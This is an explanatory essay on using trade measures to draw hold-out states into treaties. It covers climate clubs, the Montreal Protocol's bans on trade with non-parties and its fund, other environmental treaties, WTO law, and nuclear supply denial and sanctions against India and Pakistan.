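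He illustrated the effect with the United States, assuming a $25 carbon price and a club that already included the other rich countries. Without a tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6 billion outside and gains $35.5 billion inside. Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States earns by taxing the remaining outsiders, and the rest from avoiding $15.6 billion in trade losses. The gain from taxing outsiders therefore shrinks as the club grows, and disappears once everyone has joined.

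No region joined the club in any version without a tariff. When Nordhaus started the simulation with the countries that had accepted limits under Kyoto and gave them no penalty, the group always fell apart. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 2 or 3% brought every region in. At $50, a 5% tariff secured more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring everyone in, and with medium tariffs the world's average carbon price was lower than under the $50 target. The higher price made membership much more expensive without making exclusion any worse. Raising the cost of restraint in the ten-state example moves the tipping point in the same way.

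Canada joined in 88% of the versions that had a tariff, while South Africa, whose economy depends heavily on coal, joined in 45%. Most regions that stayed out still gained from the club, because the members' emission cuts helped them more than the low tariffs hurt them. In 69 of 600 cases, however, a region ended up worse off than with no club.

The results depend on the assumption that non-members do not retaliate. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend trade law so that it permits the tariffs, which conflict with existing trade agreements, and forbids retaliation. A more recent proposal, *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026), aims to work without amendments. Nordhaus offered his club as an extended example, not a draft treaty, and warned that it could endanger the open trading system.

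### When outsiders retaliate

Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane*, dropped the assumption that outsiders won't retaliate against the tariffs. Retaliation hurts a small club most, because its members trade mainly with outsiders. Below a certain size, tariffs therefore make membership less attractive than it would be without sanctions, and above that size they make it more attractive. An empty club is always stable. Retaliation has a similar effect in the ten-state example. If it doubles a member's loss to 1 for each outsider, a state needs eight other members instead of seven to gain from joining.

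Retaliation is a particular problem when the hold-out is large. Hagen and Schneider cite a study by Böhringer and Rutherford, which found that even a trade war was not a credible way to force the United States back into the Paris climate agreement because American market power is too great. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) found that an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending partly on how much countries differ.

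Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change*, allowed retaliation in a more detailed model with 19 countries and regions and 18 industries. Carbon border taxes, which charge imports for the emissions from making them, achieved only 3.4% of the emission cuts lost to free-riding, partly because most emissions come from goods and services that never cross a border. A climate club did much better, but its results depended on who started it.

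| Founding members | Highest carbon price that every country accepts | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 a ton | 13.4% |
| EU and United States | $53 a ton | 18.6% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 a ton | 28.0% |

The best possible worldwide carbon price would cut emissions by 41.0% in the same model. With the EU and the United States as founders, countries joined in rounds. Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey joined first because they trade heavily with the founders. Each new member made exclusion more costly for the countries still outside, and Australia and India joined last.

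These results look more hopeful than Hagen and Schneider's, partly because Farrokhi and Lashkaripour assumed that the founders would follow the club's rules, and checked only that the founders ended up better off than before the club existed. A committed founding group can carry a club past its tipping point. The model does not cover the political question of whether governments would stay committed through the early rounds, while outsiders were taxing their exports.

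Bourany (2025), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, looked for the combination of members, carbon price and tariff that would maximize world welfare. His best club has a carbon price of $110 and a 50% tariff on outsiders, and it excludes several fossil-fuel producers, including Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. These countries earn a great deal from oil and gas and trade relatively little else. Since a country cannot lose more than its trade is worth, they would refuse all but a very low carbon price, whatever the tariff. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, Saudi Arabia and Russia join at $53, so the two models differ on how far trade pressure can move an oil exporter.

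Oil income is a private prize like v in the ten-state example. Bourany found that the club could bring in the oil producers, and even reach the ideal worldwide carbon price, if its members put tariffs directly on fossil fuels. The tariffs work because oil producers depend on foreign buyers, so they reduce the income that the producers were staying out to protect. A similar tariff would not work on a weapon that a state builds for its own defence, because the state doesn't sell it abroad.

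### Total effort and the weakest link

The examples so far concern goods that depend on total effort, where each state's restraint adds to the result. If one state in ten holds out, a tenth of the benefit is lost. Limiting climate change is roughly this type of good, since a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a country emits it.

Other public goods depend on the state that does least. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described these weakest-link goods in 1983, using the example of a low-lying island where each owner maintains part of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest section, however high the others are. Smallpox eradication was similar, because the virus could spread again from any country where it survived.

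In a variant of the ten-state example, each state receives 10 if all ten restrain and nothing if any state does not. Restraint still reduces a state's payoff by 6. When nine states restrain, the tenth gets 4 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it joins even without a trade ban. It cannot free-ride, because there is no benefit until it takes part. The outcome in which no state restrains is also stable, because a state that restrained while another held out would lose 6 and gain nothing. States in this situation need assurance that all the others will act. A state that is willing but too poor to do its part needs help, and penalising it would achieve little.

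A hold-out with a private prize is far more dangerous to a weakest-link good than to a total-effort good. Suppose the last state outside has a prize of 20 and would want at least 16 in compensation for joining, whichever type of good is involved. With a total-effort good protected by a trade ban, its accession would bring the other nine states only 1.5 each, or 13.5 altogether, so they would do better to leave it outside. With a weakest-link good, its accession would bring them 4 each, or 36 altogether. They could afford to pay it the 16, and would also have much more reason to threaten it. If they paid, however, other states might claim to have prizes of their own.

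Some dangers lie between the two types. Nordhaus considered a climate with a catastrophic threshold, where damage becomes unlimited once emissions pass a certain level. If emissions are just below that level, every country's restraint is essential, as with a weakest-link good. He thought an agreement to stay below the threshold might survive one country's temptation to leave but not the manoeuvres of several, because many different ways of sharing the cuts would avoid the catastrophe. If nobody knows where the threshold lies, no country can be sure that its own restraint is decisive, and the ordinary free-rider problem returns.

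Preventing nuclear proliferation also has features of both kinds of good. Like a total-effort good, the NPT still benefits its members even though a few nuclear-armed states remain outside it. Export controls on weapons technology are closer to a weakest-link good, because a single willing supplier, such as A. Q. Khan's network in Pakistan, can provide what every other state refuses to sell.

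## Trade bans on outsiders, from the Montreal Protocol to fisheries

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban is the best-known attempt to make staying outside a treaty cost more than joining it. Governments adopted the Protocol in September 1987, and it came into force in January 1989. At first it limited only chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and electronics cleaning, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Every state has since joined, but the effect of the Protocol's rules on trade with outsiders, set out in Article 4, is hard to measure because members also had other ways of attracting them.

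### What Article 4 bans

The original wording of the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, begins by requiring each member to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of the Protocol coming into force. From January 1990, a non-member with a CFC factory could sell only at home and to other non-members.

The rule on exports was weaker at first. From 1993, developing countries that had joined had to stop selling the chemicals to outsiders, but richer members could continue. The Protocol caps each country's consumption, which it counts as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to outsiders. A member that made 100 tonnes of CFCs and sold 30 tonnes to an outsider had consumed 70 tonnes under the old count and 100 under the new one. Every tonne sold to an outsider therefore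 left one tonne less for customers at home. The change was meant to make exporters persuade their customers to join, according to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a ten-year review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Amendments agreed in 1990 and 1992 banned all members from exporting to outsiders.

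Article 4 also covers goods that contain the chemicals. Members listed six kinds: air conditioners for cars and trucks, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers (ingredients for plastic foam). The list took effect in May 1992, and members that had not objected to it had a year to ban imports of these goods from outsiders. Members never made similar lists for chemicals added to the treaty later. The main producers had joined by then, and the chemicals would have disappeared before the bans on goods could start.

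The most ambitious provision concerned goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. These ranged from circuit boards cleaned with CFCs to flash-frozen food, and the Protocol gave members five years to decide whether a ban was feasible. In 1993 their technical panel reported that laboratories could sometimes find traces of the chemicals, but that CFCs used to clean electronics left nothing to detect. The panel thought the cost of testing far outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer. Members dropped the plan that year but asked the panel to keep the question under review.

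Members also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to outsiders and could not give new subsidies, credits or insurance for those exports. Equipment for recycling CFCs or developing alternatives was exempt, so outsiders could still buy what they needed to stop using CFCs.

As members added chemicals to the treaty, they extended the bans.

| Chemicals | Agreed in | Ban on imports from outsiders | Ban on exports to outsiders |
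|---|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs and halons | 1987 | January 1990 | January 1993 |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | 1990 | August 1993 | August 1993 |
| HBFCs, a little-used group of substitutes | 1992 | June 1995 | June 1995 |
| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | 1992 | November 2000 | November 2000 |
| HCFCs, a milder replacement for CFCs | 1992 | January 2004 | January 2004 |
| HFCs, a replacement that is harmless to ozone but warms the climate | 2016 | January 2033 | January 2033 |

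### Who counts as an outsider

Under paragraph 8, a state outside the treaty can escape the trade ban without joining if a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and it has submitted data to prove this. The ban therefore depends on a state's conduct as well as its membership. A state that takes this route has no vote and no claim on the treaty's funds, so it has little reason to choose this over joining unless it cannot join or objects to membership itself.

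Paragraph 9 in the current wording of UNEP's *Article 4* defines outsiders chemical by chemical. A state that has joined the original Protocol but not the amendment covering methyl chloroform is an outsider for methyl chloroform. Members can tighten the treaty in two ways. As DeSombre (2000) explained in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, a two-thirds majority can bring forward the deadlines for chemicals already covered, and the change binds every member after six months, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Paragraph 9 therefore puts trade pressure on members that might otherwise stop at the commitments they first made.

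National laws follow the same scheme. New Zealand's *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2018* treat a country as a party for HFCs only if it has joined the Kigali Amendment, which covers those gases. They also keep a separate category of "complying country".

Members have applied the definition leniently. When the ban on trade in HCFCs was about to start, many developing countries had not ratified the amendments on those chemicals. In 2003 the members agreed not to treat these countries as outsiders until their own HCFC limits took effect, then due in 2016.

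The Kigali Amendment of 2016 delays the trade ban much longer. It came into force in 2019, but its changes to Article 4 start in January 2033, provided that at least 70 states have ratified. That is a year after the slowest group of countries, which includes India and the Gulf states, must make its first cut in HFCs. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that more than 150 countries had agreed to Kigali's cuts by 2023. They did so before any trade penalty for staying out had taken effect, although a country that exports air conditioners must already plan for 2033.

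### Two reasons for the ban

Negotiators wanted to widen the treaty's membership and to stop the industry from moving to countries outside it. Looking back, some thought the main purpose was to bring states in, while others saw new members as a side effect of measures against relocation.

The two aims depend on each other, because a company can move to escape the treaty only if some countries remain outside it. Without a ban, a CFC producer could have built a plant in such a country and shipped its output back. The OECD found very few recorded cases of this. But DeSombre described companies from rich countries that continued production through joint ventures in developing countries, which had ten extra years under the treaty to phase out CFCs. The trade ban could not prevent this, because the rich and developing countries involved were all members.

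A trade ban's aim also affects how a hold-out sees it. A ban meant to prevent relocation protects the members' own restrictions from being undone, and would make sense even if no other state ever joined. A ban meant to bring about accession is an attempt to change another government's policy. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol serves both aims, which strengthens its legal position and, as Barrett argued, makes the threat credible.

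### How states joined

According to the OECD, very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined the Montreal Protocol before 1990, although the trade rules were already in the text. By 1997 the Protocol had 163 parties. The 24 states still outside had a combined population of about 120 million, and most were newly formed or at war. East Timor's ratification in September 2009 made membership universal.

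States took longer to ratify the amendments than the original Protocol. In 1997 only 116 had ratified the 1990 amendment and 72 the 1992 amendment. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, calculated that developed countries took an average of 4.67 years to ratify the original Protocol and developing countries 6.93. For the 1992 amendment the averages were 5.43 and 7.92 years. Many states were therefore outsiders for some chemicals for years, apparently without much difficulty.

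South Korea is the best evidence that the trade ban worked. It made 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. The cost of adapting appeared to be much higher than the aid it could expect. But South Korea exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the trade rules threatened its access to markets in the United States and Europe. It joined the Protocol in 1992.

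South Korea joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. Much of the danger to its electronics exports came from members' plan to ban goods made with CFCs, which they abandoned in 1993. A threat that members later found impossible to carry out may therefore have helped persuade one of the most important hold-outs to join. The OECD lists other motives, including public concern about the ozone layer, technical help, the ten-year delay for developing countries, and signals from multinational companies that they would abandon CFCs. It could not say how much weight each had.

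The threat of a trade ban worried India and China less than it worried other countries. They had nearly 40% of the world's population, expected to need many more refrigerators, and had markets large enough to support their own CFC industries. Both governments made it clear that they would join only if they received enough money, and the rich countries agreed to pay.

### The Multilateral Fund

In London in 1990, the Montreal Protocol's members created a fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying with the treaty. It covers countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person each year. Rich members contribute in proportion to what they pay the UN. An executive committee of seven developing and seven developed countries approves projects, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry them out. The World Bank's projects,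 for example, bring new equipment to factories that made or used CFCs.

The fund began with $160 million for 1991–93, and members set aside another $80 million for the accession of India and China. They added $510 million for 1994–96 and $540 million for 1997–99. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and the OECD credits the fund with bringing them in. After that, so few outsiders remained to trade with that the trade ban made joining the better choice for almost everyone else. This is the tipping point in Barrett's model, and the fund paid for the hardest steps towards it.

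The sums were small compared with the trade at stake. One year of South Korea's electronics exports was worth more than fifty times the fund's first three-year budget. South Korea took nothing from the fund, because its consumption was for a time too high to qualify for aid, and it later agreed to a request not to draw on the fund.

The timing of new memberships does not show whether money or trade mattered more. Membership rose quickly after the London meeting, which created the fund but also extended the export ban to all members and brought more chemicals under the treaty. The cases of South Korea and India are better evidence. South Korea depended on exports and had reason to fear the ban, while India had a large economy that could supply itself and had to be paid to join.

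Payment also caused problems. The OECD noted that some countries quickly acquired factories making ozone-depleting chemicals to claim more compensation, and that every tightening of the treaty became a negotiation about money.

### Substitutes and producers

DeSombre disputes the explanation that states joined simply because CFCs were easy to replace, at least for the treaty's early years. DuPont, the largest American producer, stopped looking for most substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when governments were already negotiating the Protocol. That year, an industry group said that fully satisfactory alternatives would not be available in the foreseeable future. Many substitutes then cost five to ten times as much as CFCs. They became competitive partly because the United States taxed ozone-depleting chemicals according to the damage they did. The tax on CFC-11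 was $1.37 a pound in 1990 and $5.35 by 1995. By the mid-1990s, the tax had roughly tripled the price of many of the chemicals it covered.

Cheap substitutes did not cause the 1987 agreement, but they may have contributed to later accessions. Most developing countries joined after 1990, when substitutes for use in electronics and food packaging were on sale and others were appearing. Joining had become cheaper, in part because the treaty had guaranteed companies a market for the substitutes they developed.

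Producers had their own reasons for supporting the Protocol. American companies expected strict rules at home whatever happened abroad, and they preferred rules that also bound their foreign competitors. Companies developing substitutes would gain customers in every country that joined. These interests help explain why the United States pushed for a treaty and a trade ban, but not why a country without a CFC industry signed the treaty.

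Manufacturers that kept using CFCs also lost sales. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, before the ban on goods containing CFCs took effect, while Chinese companies that had switched to other refrigerants exported more. China later brought its phase-out forward by five years. Much of the pressure to switch came from buyers in rich countries and would have existed without Article 4.

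The ban therefore probably led states that exported goods covered by the treaty to join sooner, and made staying out less attractive as membership grew. It is much less likely that the ban alone would have produced universal membership.

### What the statistics can show

Because all members of the Montreal Protocol adopted its trade ban together, nobody can compare the Protocol with a version that lacked the ban. Lundberg and colleagues asked instead whether countries ratify amendments faster when they have signed more trade agreements. If outsiders risk losing trade, countries with more trade at stake should ratify sooner.

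The study covers the 1990, 1992, 1997 and 1999 amendments to the Montreal Protocol. It leaves out the original treaty because most states had joined it before trade agreements began to mention ozone. The model estimates the chance that a country that has not yet ratified an amendment does so in a given year, taking into account how many trade agreements the country belongs to and how many clauses in them deal with ozone-depleting chemicals. Forty-four of the agreements in the data contain at least one such clause. One of the two versions of the analysis controls for fixed differences between countries and for changes that affected all countries in the same year.

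| Amendment | Increase in yearly chance of ratifying, for trade agreements | Further increase, for ozone clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 (London) | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| 1992 (Copenhagen) | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| 1997 (Montreal) | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| 1999 (Beijing) | 8–48% | 16–77% |

Trade pressure could explain this pattern, but so could a tendency for governments that are opening their economies to join more treaties of every kind. The wide ranges show how much the results depend on the method. Because the study measures the effect of trade agreements, it is only indirect evidence about the ban.

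The study also compared countries' use of the chemicals in the three years before and after they signed one of 265 trade agreements. After agreements without an ozone clause, CFC use, weighted by damage to ozone, rose by about 980 tonnes relative to the Protocol's targets, although countries on average stayed within their limits. After agreements with a clause, use fell relative to the targets. It made no difference whether the clause could be enforced through the agreement's own dispute procedure.

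### Taiwan, the outsider that complied

Taiwan's disputed statehood kept it out of the Montreal Protocol, but it was a large exporter of electronics and other manufactured goods, and the Protocol's trade rules could have seriously harmed its economy. It wrote the Protocol's limits into its own law and cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals on much the same schedule as developed countries.

Other governments still had to decide whether the Montreal Protocol obliged them to ban trade with Taiwan. In June 1993 a minute in the British government's files, *Montreal Protocol* (1993), recorded that Britain had asked the European Commission and the other member states to agree that Article 4 did not apply to Taiwan. Article 4 bans trade with "any State not party", which on this argument does not cover a territory that a government does not recognise as a state. The European regulation referred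 instead to "non-Parties", a term that could include Taiwan, so Britain asked for the treaty's wording. A few days later a British government lawyer, Jill Barrett (1993), in *Montreal Protocol*, found that the new draft had made the change in four articles but left "non-Party" in a fifth.

This reading spared Taiwan from the ban, but it also made Taiwan ineligible for the procedure that lets outsiders prove their compliance. The paragraph 8 exemption, like the ban, applies only to a "State". Members relied instead on Taiwan's actual conduct and their own discretion.

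Taiwan has continued to follow the treaty. The WTO's *Chinese Taipei #5967 (v.1)* (2020) records an import ban under Taiwanese rules on chemicals controlled by the Protocol, and in 2023 Taiwan proposed limits on HFC imports to match the Kigali Amendment. The risk of losing export markets gives an economy that depends on exports a strong reason to comply, even when it cannot join. Taiwan's case also shows the value of exempting non-members that comply, since a ban based on membership alone would have punished Taiwan for something it could not change.

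### Where the ban stops

The trade ban works against outsiders but not against members that cheat. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that no country was supposed to be producing for ordinary uses, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government, a member since 1991, responded with inspections and prosecutions. Emissions had fallen back by 2019.

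Once every state had joined the Protocol, the ban on trade with non-members, which had helped to bring them in, no longer had a target. Suspending China's trading privileges, a step that members had never taken against anyone, would have had little effect on a hidden industry that sold mainly to Chinese foam makers. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, argues that the episode exposed wider weaknesses. It cites official reviews that found a range of vulnerabilities in the Protocol's institutions, and it doubts that those institutions are ready for the phase-down of HFCs (EIA, 2025).

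Smuggling limited the effect of the trade bans in the 1990s, when illegal trade in ozone-depleting chemicals amounted to an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year. DeSombre traced much of the demand to American car owners, because converting an air conditioner cost $200 to $800, and a garage could earn up to $2,000 from a canister of smuggled CFCs. Smugglers disguised their cargo as recycled chemicals or as supplies for developing countries, both of which members could still legally trade. Much of it probably came from Russia, which was also a member. The other members offered Russia financial help, and Russia restricted its exports of the chemicals.

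### Other treaties with rules for outsiders

Few treaties copy Article 4 exactly. The 1973 Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) lets members trade with an outsider if it provides documents comparable to the convention's own permits. Wildlife traders exploited this by moving illegal animals and plants through non-member countries to make them look legal. In 1994 members began accepting an outsider's documents only if it had told the secretariat which authorities and scientific institutions were responsible for them. As de Anzizu (2023) points out in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, this gives the secretariat some control over outsiders' documents.

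The Basel Convention of 1989 forbids members to send hazardous waste to outsiders or accept it from them. But Article 11 lets a member make a separate agreement with an outsider if the agreement protects the environment as well as the convention does. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and trades waste with members under such agreements. De Anzizu regards the lack of central control over these agreements as a weakness. The exception also removes much of the reason to join, because a large outsider can get nearly all the benefits of membership through a side agreement.

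The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets stricter trade rules for more dangerous chemicals. Members may never send nerve agents and similar chemicals to outsiders. Since April 2000 they have also been barred from trading with outsiders in certain weapons ingredients with modest commercial uses. They may still export chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, if the buyer's government gives an assurance about the final use. American chemical companies, which stood to lose export sales, urged the US Senate to approve the convention, and the United States ratified it days before it came into force. The ban has not brought in Egypt, Israel or North Korea, whose governments have had security reasons for staying out and less chemical trade to lose. Syria joined in 2013, but under threat of military force.

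Fishing organisations have used trade bans against individual countries. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas, which sets catch limits, found that ships flying the flags of Belize, Honduras and Panama were catching bluefin tuna while ignoring its rules. In 1996 it told members to stop importing bluefin from all three. Most of the catch went to Japan, so Japanese customs could enforce most of the ban. Panama joined in 1998, Honduras in 2001 and Belize in 2005, and the commission lifted the bans as their conduct improved.

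The tuna bans show how hard it is to penalise a state for the acts of private shipowners. A shipowner can change flags in days, and many moved to registers in other countries, so the commission then had to act against some of those countries too. Each ban protected the fish only while shipowners found it harder to get another flag. The commission also banned bluefin from Equatorial Guinea, which was a member, so it was penalising states for their conduct and not only for staying outside. Likewise, under the Fish Stocks Agreement, a state must respect the limits if it wants access to the fish.

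### The plastics treaty

Governments began negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution in 2022. Before their second session in 2023, the European Union, Norway, Ecuador, the Cook Islands and several others proposed rules on trade with outsiders. De Anzizu, writing for a legal advocacy group, supported the rules partly because they would prevent leakage. Leakage would also give companies less reason to look for alternatives. She wanted the treaty's secretariat to have some control over how members applied the rules.

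De Anzizu also advised that restrictions on outsiders should mirror those between members. But she suggested that negotiators consider banning all imports from outsiders of any plastic, raw material or waste covered by the treaty, which would be stricter on outsiders if members could still trade those goods with one another. The Montreal Protocol also let members buy CFCs from each other during the phase-out, but there was a reason to treat them differently from outsiders, since each member that supplied CFCs had a falling limit on its production.

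The plastics treaty talks in Geneva in August 2025 ended without an agreement, and a one-day session in February 2026 was mainly for choosing a new chair. The biggest dispute was over limits on plastic production, which major oil and petrochemical producers opposed. A trade ban on outsiders depends on how this dispute is settled, because the ban has to be based on a restriction that members accept themselves. The negotiators also worked by consensus, so the governments most likely to stay outside the treaty could block a clause aimed at them.

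Supporters of strict limits could write a treaty without those governments. The clause would then matter much more but be harder to sustain. Because plastic is in most traded goods, a small group of members would lose a lot of trade in the early years, before membership reached a tipping point. Detection would also be a problem, as it was for goods made with CFCs. Customs officers can recognise a plastic bottle, but they may not be able to tell which additives a factory used.

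### Whether trade law allows the bans

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, appears to forbid these trade bans. Article I requires each WTO member to give the goods of all other members any advantage it gives to one country's goods, and Article XI prohibits most import and export bans. A country that allowed imports of methyl chloroform from parties to the Montreal Protocol but banned them from a WTO member outside the relevant amendment would seem to violate both articles.

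Article XX of the GATT allows exceptions for measures "necessary" to protect human, animal or plant life or health, and for measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources if the country also restricts its own production or consumption. In both cases, the country must not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or as a disguised restriction on trade.

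In the Shrimp-Turtle case, India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged a US ban on shrimp from countries that did not require their fishing boats to protect sea turtles, chiefly by fitting nets with devices that let turtles escape. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body held that sea turtles were an exhaustible natural resource and that the ban could qualify for an exception under Article XX, even though it depended on how foreigners caught the shrimp. But it found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. The United States had negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the complainants, and it had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own instead of accepting any that worked equally well.

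The United States then revised its guidelines to accept comparable programmes and tried to negotiate an agreement with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained again, and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement, so another country's refusal could not block the measure.

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol does well by these standards. Members negotiated it in a treaty open to all states, they restrict their own production, and paragraph 8 lets an outsider trade if it complies. That exemption mattered for Taiwan, which had the same controls as the members, because a ban on its trade would have been hard to justify as anything but arbitrary. A year before the first Shrimp-Turtle ruling, the OECD identified most of these points but declined to predict the outcome of a dispute. It reported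 that no country had brought one over the Protocol.

Other trade measures are harder to justify under Article XX of the GATT. A rule that penalised outsiders for not joining, whatever their conduct, would face the objection that succeeded in the WTO's Shrimp–Turtle case in 1998. So would a ban by a few countries that had not seriously tried to negotiate with the rest. A tariff on all of an outsider's goods, such as Nordhaus proposed for climate, fits Article XX less well because most of the goods have little to do with the harm. Countries that ban trade in materials for weapons can instead rely on Article XXI, which covers essential security interests.

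Trade law also has less force than it did when the Appellate Body decided these cases. That body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a WTO panel can therefore keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. Members of a treaty that bans trade with an outsider now risk more from the outsider's tariffs than from a lawsuit.

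## Sanctions and supply denial against nuclear hold-outs

Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the NPT does not ban trade with outsiders. Article III lets members sell nuclear material or equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if IAEA safeguards cover the goods. For two decades this gave outsiders easier terms than members. A member without nuclear weapons had to open all its nuclear activities to inspectors, while India could buy a foreign reactor, admit inspectors to that one and keep them out of the rest. In 1992 supplier governments began requiring outsiders to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities too, but they exempted India in 2008.

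### The bargain India refused

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China to keep nuclear weapons. In exchange for the other members forgoing them, Article IV promises every member access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all members, including these five, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

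India took part in the negotiations but rejected the treaty. In April 1968 the Indian diplomat Husain (1968), in *NPT and Security Assurances*, listed his government's public objections: the draft did not stop the five nuclear powers from building more weapons, had no purposeful link to disarmament, would hamper other countries' peaceful nuclear work, and required only states without weapons to accept inspections. Nine days later Indira Gandhi's adviser Haksar (1968), in *instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, compared the draft to the peace treaty with Japan, which India had refused to sign because it was unequal. That June the UN General Assembly endorsed the text by 95 votes to 4, with India among the 21 abstainers, according to *NPT@50* from the Indian defence institute IDSA.

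The complaint about the five nuclear powers' own weapons proved sound, because the world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s. But India also wanted to protect the weapon option built into its civilian programme, a motive it did not state publicly but which IDSA acknowledges. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, so India had much to gain by staying out, and fairer terms might not have been enough to bring it in. India still rules out joining as a non-nuclear state while others keep their weapons, according to Domain-b's *Joining nuclear ban treaty out of question, India reiterates at UN meet*.

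### Closing the nuclear market

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it, and India denied breaking its promise to Canada. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India within two years.

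A committee of NPT members had already drawn up a "trigger list" of goods to export only under safeguards, but France, a major exporter, was outside the treaty. The US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, wanted a group of exporters that included France. Papers in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* show that he assured the French foreign minister that the group would decide by consensus. France could therefore block a requirement for full-scope safeguards, which are inspections of all nuclear activities in the buyer's country. American officials worried that countries without a nuclear industry would see the group as a "cartel", and the National Security Archive notes that this became a lasting complaint.

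The Nuclear Suppliers Group first met in London in November 1975 and now has 48 members, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Member governments agree on common export guidelines without a treaty and apply them through national law, so they do not need the buyer's consent.

France dropped its resistance to requiring full-scope safeguards in the early 1990s. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) announced that its 27 members, meeting in Warsaw in April 1992, had made these safeguards a condition of all significant new exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. They allowed an exception for items essential to the safety of existing plants, and agreed to control about 65 dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

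The embargo had gaps from the beginning. When US law stopped American fuel deliveries to India's Tarapur power station, France took over as supplier in the early 1980s. In 2001 Russia sent fuel there under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's safety exception, although most members objected. In 1978, under American pressure, France cancelled a plant for extracting plutonium that it had agreed to supply to Pakistan, and Pakistan concentrated on uranium enrichment instead. A. Q. Khan had brought designs from the Netherlands, and his agents bought parts from European companies.

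Supply denial slowed India's nuclear power programme. India had to copy the Canadian reactor design and build most of its plants itself, and by 2008 a shortage of uranium kept many of them running well below capacity. Supply denial had much less effect on weapons development. India made plutonium in reactors that no supplier could shut down, and by 1998 both India and Pakistan were ready to test.

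### The 1998 tests

India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan on 28 and 30 May. Bill Clinton had offered Pakistan aid and fighter aircraft not to test, but its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, thought he had to respond to India's tests.

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1172 on 6 June 1998. The resolution "demands" only that India and Pakistan stop testing. It "calls upon" them to end their weapons programmes, stop producing material for bombs, and refrain from deploying nuclear weapons. It "urges" them to join the NPT without conditions, while recalling that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state. It only encourages other governments to prevent exports that would help the programmes. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII and set no penalty. India and Pakistan ignored nearly all of the resolution, though neither has announced a test since.

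The American penalties were tougher. A 1994 law obliged the president to punish any non-nuclear-weapon state that exploded a nuclear device, whether or not it had joined the NPT. Clinton had to end most aid, arms sales and government credit, bar American banks from lending to the two governments, and oppose loans from international lenders. Japan, India's largest aid donor, suspended new loans too.

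The World Bank postponed more than $800 million in loans to India, but India could absorb the loss. In August 1998 it raised $4.2 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad. Pakistan was far more exposed. It froze foreign-currency accounts on the day of its first nuclear test, and by the end of the year it was close to defaulting on its debts.

Within weeks of imposing sanctions on India and Pakistan for their 1998 nuclear tests, the United States began to lift them. Neither country had joined the NPT or the treaty banning nuclear tests. In July Congress exempted farm credits because American wheat growers were about to lose a sale to Pakistan. In October it let the president waive most of the remaining sanctions for a year. Clinton used the waiver that autumn, partly to prevent a collapse in Pakistan, and George W. Bush lifted the remaining test sanctions on 22 September 2001, when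 he needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban. Barrett's warning that severe threats are the hardest to carry out applies here, since the sanctions hurt American farmers and threatened to bring down a nuclear-armed government.

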